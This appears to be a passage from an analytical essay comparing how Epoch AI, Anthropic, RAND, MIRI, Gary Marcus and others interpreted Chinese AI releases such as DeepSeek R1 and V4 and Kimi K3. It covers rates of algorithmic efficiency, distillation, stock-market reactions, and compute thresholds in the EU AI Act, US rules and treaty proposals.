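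Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its paper because the figure would reveal how many chips the company had. Epoch AI estimated at the time that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000, less than a third of that. This figure leaves out some of the work, but it gives little support to the idea that DeepSeek was hiding an expensive run.

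RAND, an American think tank where Lennart Heim and colleagues studied compute policy, used nearly the same rate of efficiency improvement as Epoch AI. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) places DeepSeek in a 12-year trend in which the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Over 12 years, that makes 18 halvings, a reduction of about 262,000-fold. Almost any single model looks unremarkable next to a total that large, so the comparison doesn't show whether V3 was ahead of the trend for its date. RAND put more of the blame on the export controls, which had let DeepSeek buy chips that matched American ones, and wanted the government to restrict the H20 as well.

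Amodei also expected that several companies could match each other's reasoning models only while this kind of training was still cheap. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected new capabilities to take longer to match as companies learned to scale up reasoning. Neither forecast has clearly come true so far, because the lags that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models and CAISI measured for Chinese models have not clearly grown.

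### Higher yearly rates

Epoch AI's published estimate of yearly efficiency gains rose from threefold in 2024 to about sixfold in December 2025, in work by Ho and colleagues, and then to a best guess of tenfold in 2026. Most of this increase probably comes from a broader measure, since the threefold estimate covers only pre-training and the tenfold estimate covers all training.

The Chinese releases played a small part in these revisions. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, so no Chinese model influenced that step. Epoch AI opens its 2026 article on software progress by asking how DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months on less compute. It offers fast progress as a possible explanation, but the higher rate is based on other evidence.

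MIT researchers published three estimates of yearly efficiency gains after R1, and none is much higher than what Epoch AI assumed before it. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress since 2012 gives 2.1-fold a year. Another of their 2025 studies, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, gives about threefold. That study starts from the falling price of using models, looks only at open models to exclude the effect of competition on prices, and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. Mertens and colleagues' regression implies roughly 3.5-fold.

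MIRI's estimate is the furthest from threefold, putting overall catch-up progress at 20-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributes the difference from the 2024 rate to its newer data, from 2023 to 2025, and its inclusion of post-training. The data include DeepSeek's models, but MIRI doesn't give the Chinese releases as the reason for the new rate. Even the commenter who thought MIRI's figures were too high agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress, because it leaves out distillation and post-training.

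Raising the assumed rate of efficiency progress from threefold to tenfold a year adds 4.7 ECI points to a model's predicted score for each year since the reference model. That is more than half the amount by which R1 exceeded the prediction from GPT-4. An analyst can therefore account for much of R1's unexpectedly high score by raising the rate, without learning whether the excess came from better methods, reasoning or another company's model.

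### Distillation as an added explanation

In January 2025, Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models. He accepted DeepSeek's account of its training for the sake of argument. Patel and colleagues already thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, but they did not adjust for this when they compared V3 with the trend.

Anthropic's position changed after February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic's May policy paper *2028* (2026) attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to the talent of Chinese researchers, loopholes in export controls, and large-scale distillation. Anthropic's view of compute did not change. It argues that better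 algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't substitute for it, because finding them also takes compute. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

ChinAI, a newsletter about AI in China, objects to this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which accuses Anthropic of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". The criticism has some merit. Anthropic can point to the chip shortage if Chinese models fall behind, and to smuggling and distillation if they keep up. It doesn't estimate how much distillation contributes, so its explanation is compatible with almost any result.

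Epoch AI made the allowance explicit in April 2026, when it asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. It considered three routes:

- Inventing better methods than the leaders. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, since the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.
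- Copying the leaders' methods. This can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy from open models too, so the shortage of compute remains.
- Training on the leaders' outputs. Only this route clearly favours the companies with less compute, and Epoch AI guessed that it saves them several-fold.

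Epoch AI concluded that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it did not rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning. It also thought the compute gap between American and Chinese companies had probably changed little, which would explain why the capability gap had changed little as well. If so, the releases since R1 are consistent with compute as the main cause of capability. But the evidence for a constant compute gap is weak. Epoch AI had too little data on the companies' total compute, and in its data on individual training runs, the gap had grown somewhat.

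Policy analysts in Washington give a similar account. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity" and described distillation as another way to cope with too little compute. The Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents distillation as one response to China's "large and growing deficit" in computing power. Neither source offers a factor for adjusting compute-based estimates.

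### The case that compute matters less

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek in early 2025. In *My conversation with China's Victor*, he wrote, "I seriously doubt that the best algorithm will require millions of high-end GPUs," and suggested that with the right software, hundreds or even dozens might be enough to build intelligence. He thought China had largely caught up despite the export controls, which may even have pushed its developers towards efficiency. He also offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that no AI would be smarter than almost all humans by the end of 2027.

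Chan's testimony supports Marcus's view of the effect of scarcity, although Amodei denied that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. The releases give less support to Marcus's claim about how many chips AI needs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, far more than dozens, and its largest model since used about three times as much pre-training compute. Moonshot and DeepSeek have both argued that they need more compute to catch up. But Marcus was mainly predicting a different kind of software, so the amount of compute today's language models need can't show whether he is right.

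### More direct testing

Governments have put more work into testing Chinese models since R1, mainly through CAISI. Its tests show things that no compute figure could, such as Kimi K3's failure at the hardest browser attacks. But CAISI hasn't presented testing as a replacement for compute-based estimates, and none of the analysts above has proposed dropping those estimates.

Another reason to test models is that developers' own claims may be too favorable. DeepSeek's paper puts V4 three to six months behind the leading models. ChinaTalk wrote in *DeepSeek-V4* that the gap felt larger, and CAISI then measured a gap of about eight months.

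Amodei also described the risk in terms of capability after K3 came out. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Applying that distinction requires knowing what a model can do, and training compute is only a rough guide to that.

The table sorts the analysts by how they responded. A dash means that there is no known statement from that period.

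| Analyst | Around January 2025 | Latest position | Response | Chinese releases the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Threefold a year, pre-training only | Tenfold for all training; distillation saves several-fold (both 2026) | Higher rate and an allowance for distillation | Not for the rate; partly for distillation |
| Amodei and Anthropic | About fourfold | No new rate; distillation helps to explain the small gap (May 2026) | On trend, then distillation added | Yes, for distillation |
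| SemiAnalysis | Fourfold | — | On trend | No change known |
| RAND | 2.8-fold | — | On trend | No change known |
| MIT researchers | — | 2.1- to 3.5-fold (2025–2026) | Close to the older rate | No |
| MIRI | — | 20-fold for catching up (December 2025) | Higher rate | No, though they are in the data |
| Marcus | The best algorithm won't need millions of GPUs | — | Compute matters less | China's progress is one of his arguments |

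### The stock market's reactions

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after R1's release, and Amodei called the reaction baffling. He told ChinaTalk that people were "way overreacting" and that Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer.

The response to V4 in April 2026 was muted. On the Monday after its release, the South Korean and Taiwanese stock markets reached new highs, according to Deccan Herald. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the announcement "followed a rather predictable path", because other researchers had widely explored similar advances since R1. He added that investors already expected new competitors and that share prices reflected this.

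Another possible reason for the calm is that V4 did not look especially cheap to train. *Why DeepSeek's new model has been met with a shrug*, an Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, infers from the missing cost figure and the 16 months since V3 that DeepSeek used a great deal of computing power. The delay is poor evidence, since it may have come from DeepSeek's first trying to train V4 on Huawei chips, which the article also reports. The token and parameter counts are better evidence, and they imply that V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3.

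Markets were less calm when Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July. The main US semiconductor index fell about 10% that week, its largest weekly fall in over a year. Mint's *China’s moonshot AI adds to chip investors’ worries* reports that K3 intensified an existing sell-off. CNA's *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* also mentions profit-taking, investors' borrowing and a reported delay to Google's next Gemini model. Nvidia's shares fell only 2.21% on 17 July, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026), so K3's effect on them was at most a small fraction of R1's.

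A calm market is weak evidence that a model was no more efficient than expected. Share prices respond to changes in expected profits, and an efficient model could raise or lower the demand for chips. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that efficiency gains would probably increase spending on compute, because they make larger training runs more worthwhile. If investors have since accepted that argument, even a very efficient model might leave Nvidia's share price unchanged. Investors may also now expect efficient Chinese models, in which case the calm is evidence only of what they believe about efficiency.

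The timing of the two sell-offs also suggests that investors weren't reacting to compute figures. DeepSeek had published V3's cost and GPU-hours in December 2024, about a month before the crash. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and that people should have noticed it when it was released. When K3 came out, Moonshot had not disclosed the model's active parameters, so defensible estimates of its training compute varied by a factor of six. Axios still described K3 as approaching American performance "at a fraction of the cost". K3 may well have been cheap to use, but training it probably took more compute than training any earlier Moonshot or DeepSeek model.

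### Compute thresholds in law and treaty proposals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, and places additional duties on its developer. The count includes post-training and the generation of synthetic training data. The table compares the Chinese releases with this threshold, using Epoch AI's figures where available and otherwise the 6 × N × D rule, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

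| Position | Releases and training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Below 1e25 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2.5e24), Kimi K2 (3.0e24), DeepSeek-R1 (3.5e24), DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.6e24), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2e24), MiniMax-M1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (4.3e24), GLM-4.5 (4.4e24), Qwen3-235B (4.8e24), Kimi K2.5 (5.8e24) |
| Almost exactly at 1e25 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7e24 for pre-training alone) |
| Probably above 1e25 | Qwen3-Max (1.5e25, speculative), Kimi K3 (9.7e24 to 2.8e25) |

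V4-Pro is probably above the threshold, but DeepSeek has not published its post-training compute. The total would pass the threshold if post-training used just over 3% as much compute as pre-training, and for V3.2 DeepSeek used more than 10%. If the rule were applied only to pre-training, V4-Pro would fall below the threshold.

Kimi K2.5 is clearly below the 1e25 FLOP threshold but scored 22 ECI points higher than GPT-4, which is above it at an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP. So the threshold no longer separates more capable models from less capable ones. The Act allows the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities, and to change the threshold. There is no sign that the Commission has changed it because of the Chinese models.

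American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 1e26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and before the sell-off, so he can't have done it because of the reaction to DeepSeek. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 1e26. None of the Chinese releases reaches that threshold, and even the highest estimate for K3 is less than a third of it.

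Treaty proposals tend to set lower limits because they aim to prevent dangerous models, whereas the laws mostly require reporting and safety measures. A 2025 draft from MIRI's technical governance team would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP. Every release in the table exceeds that limit. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is probably below it, if its pre-training took about 6.5e23 FLOP, yet it scored about two points higher than o1. Distillation may explain that score, but a limit on the student model's compute would still have permitted the model.

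The Chinese models have had little visible influence on the debate about these limits. Amodei and RAND both used DeepSeek to argue for tighter chip controls, but neither asked for a lower compute threshold. Barnett comes closest to connecting the models with the limits, because he used V3's innovations to test what a compute cap would prevent. He found that even strict caps would have allowed many of them, which implies that efficiency would keep improving under a treaty. If it improved at MIRI's 20-fold yearly rate, then after one year a developer could use 1e24 FLOP to reach a capability that had previously taken 2e25 FLOP, which is about the compute used to train GPT-4.
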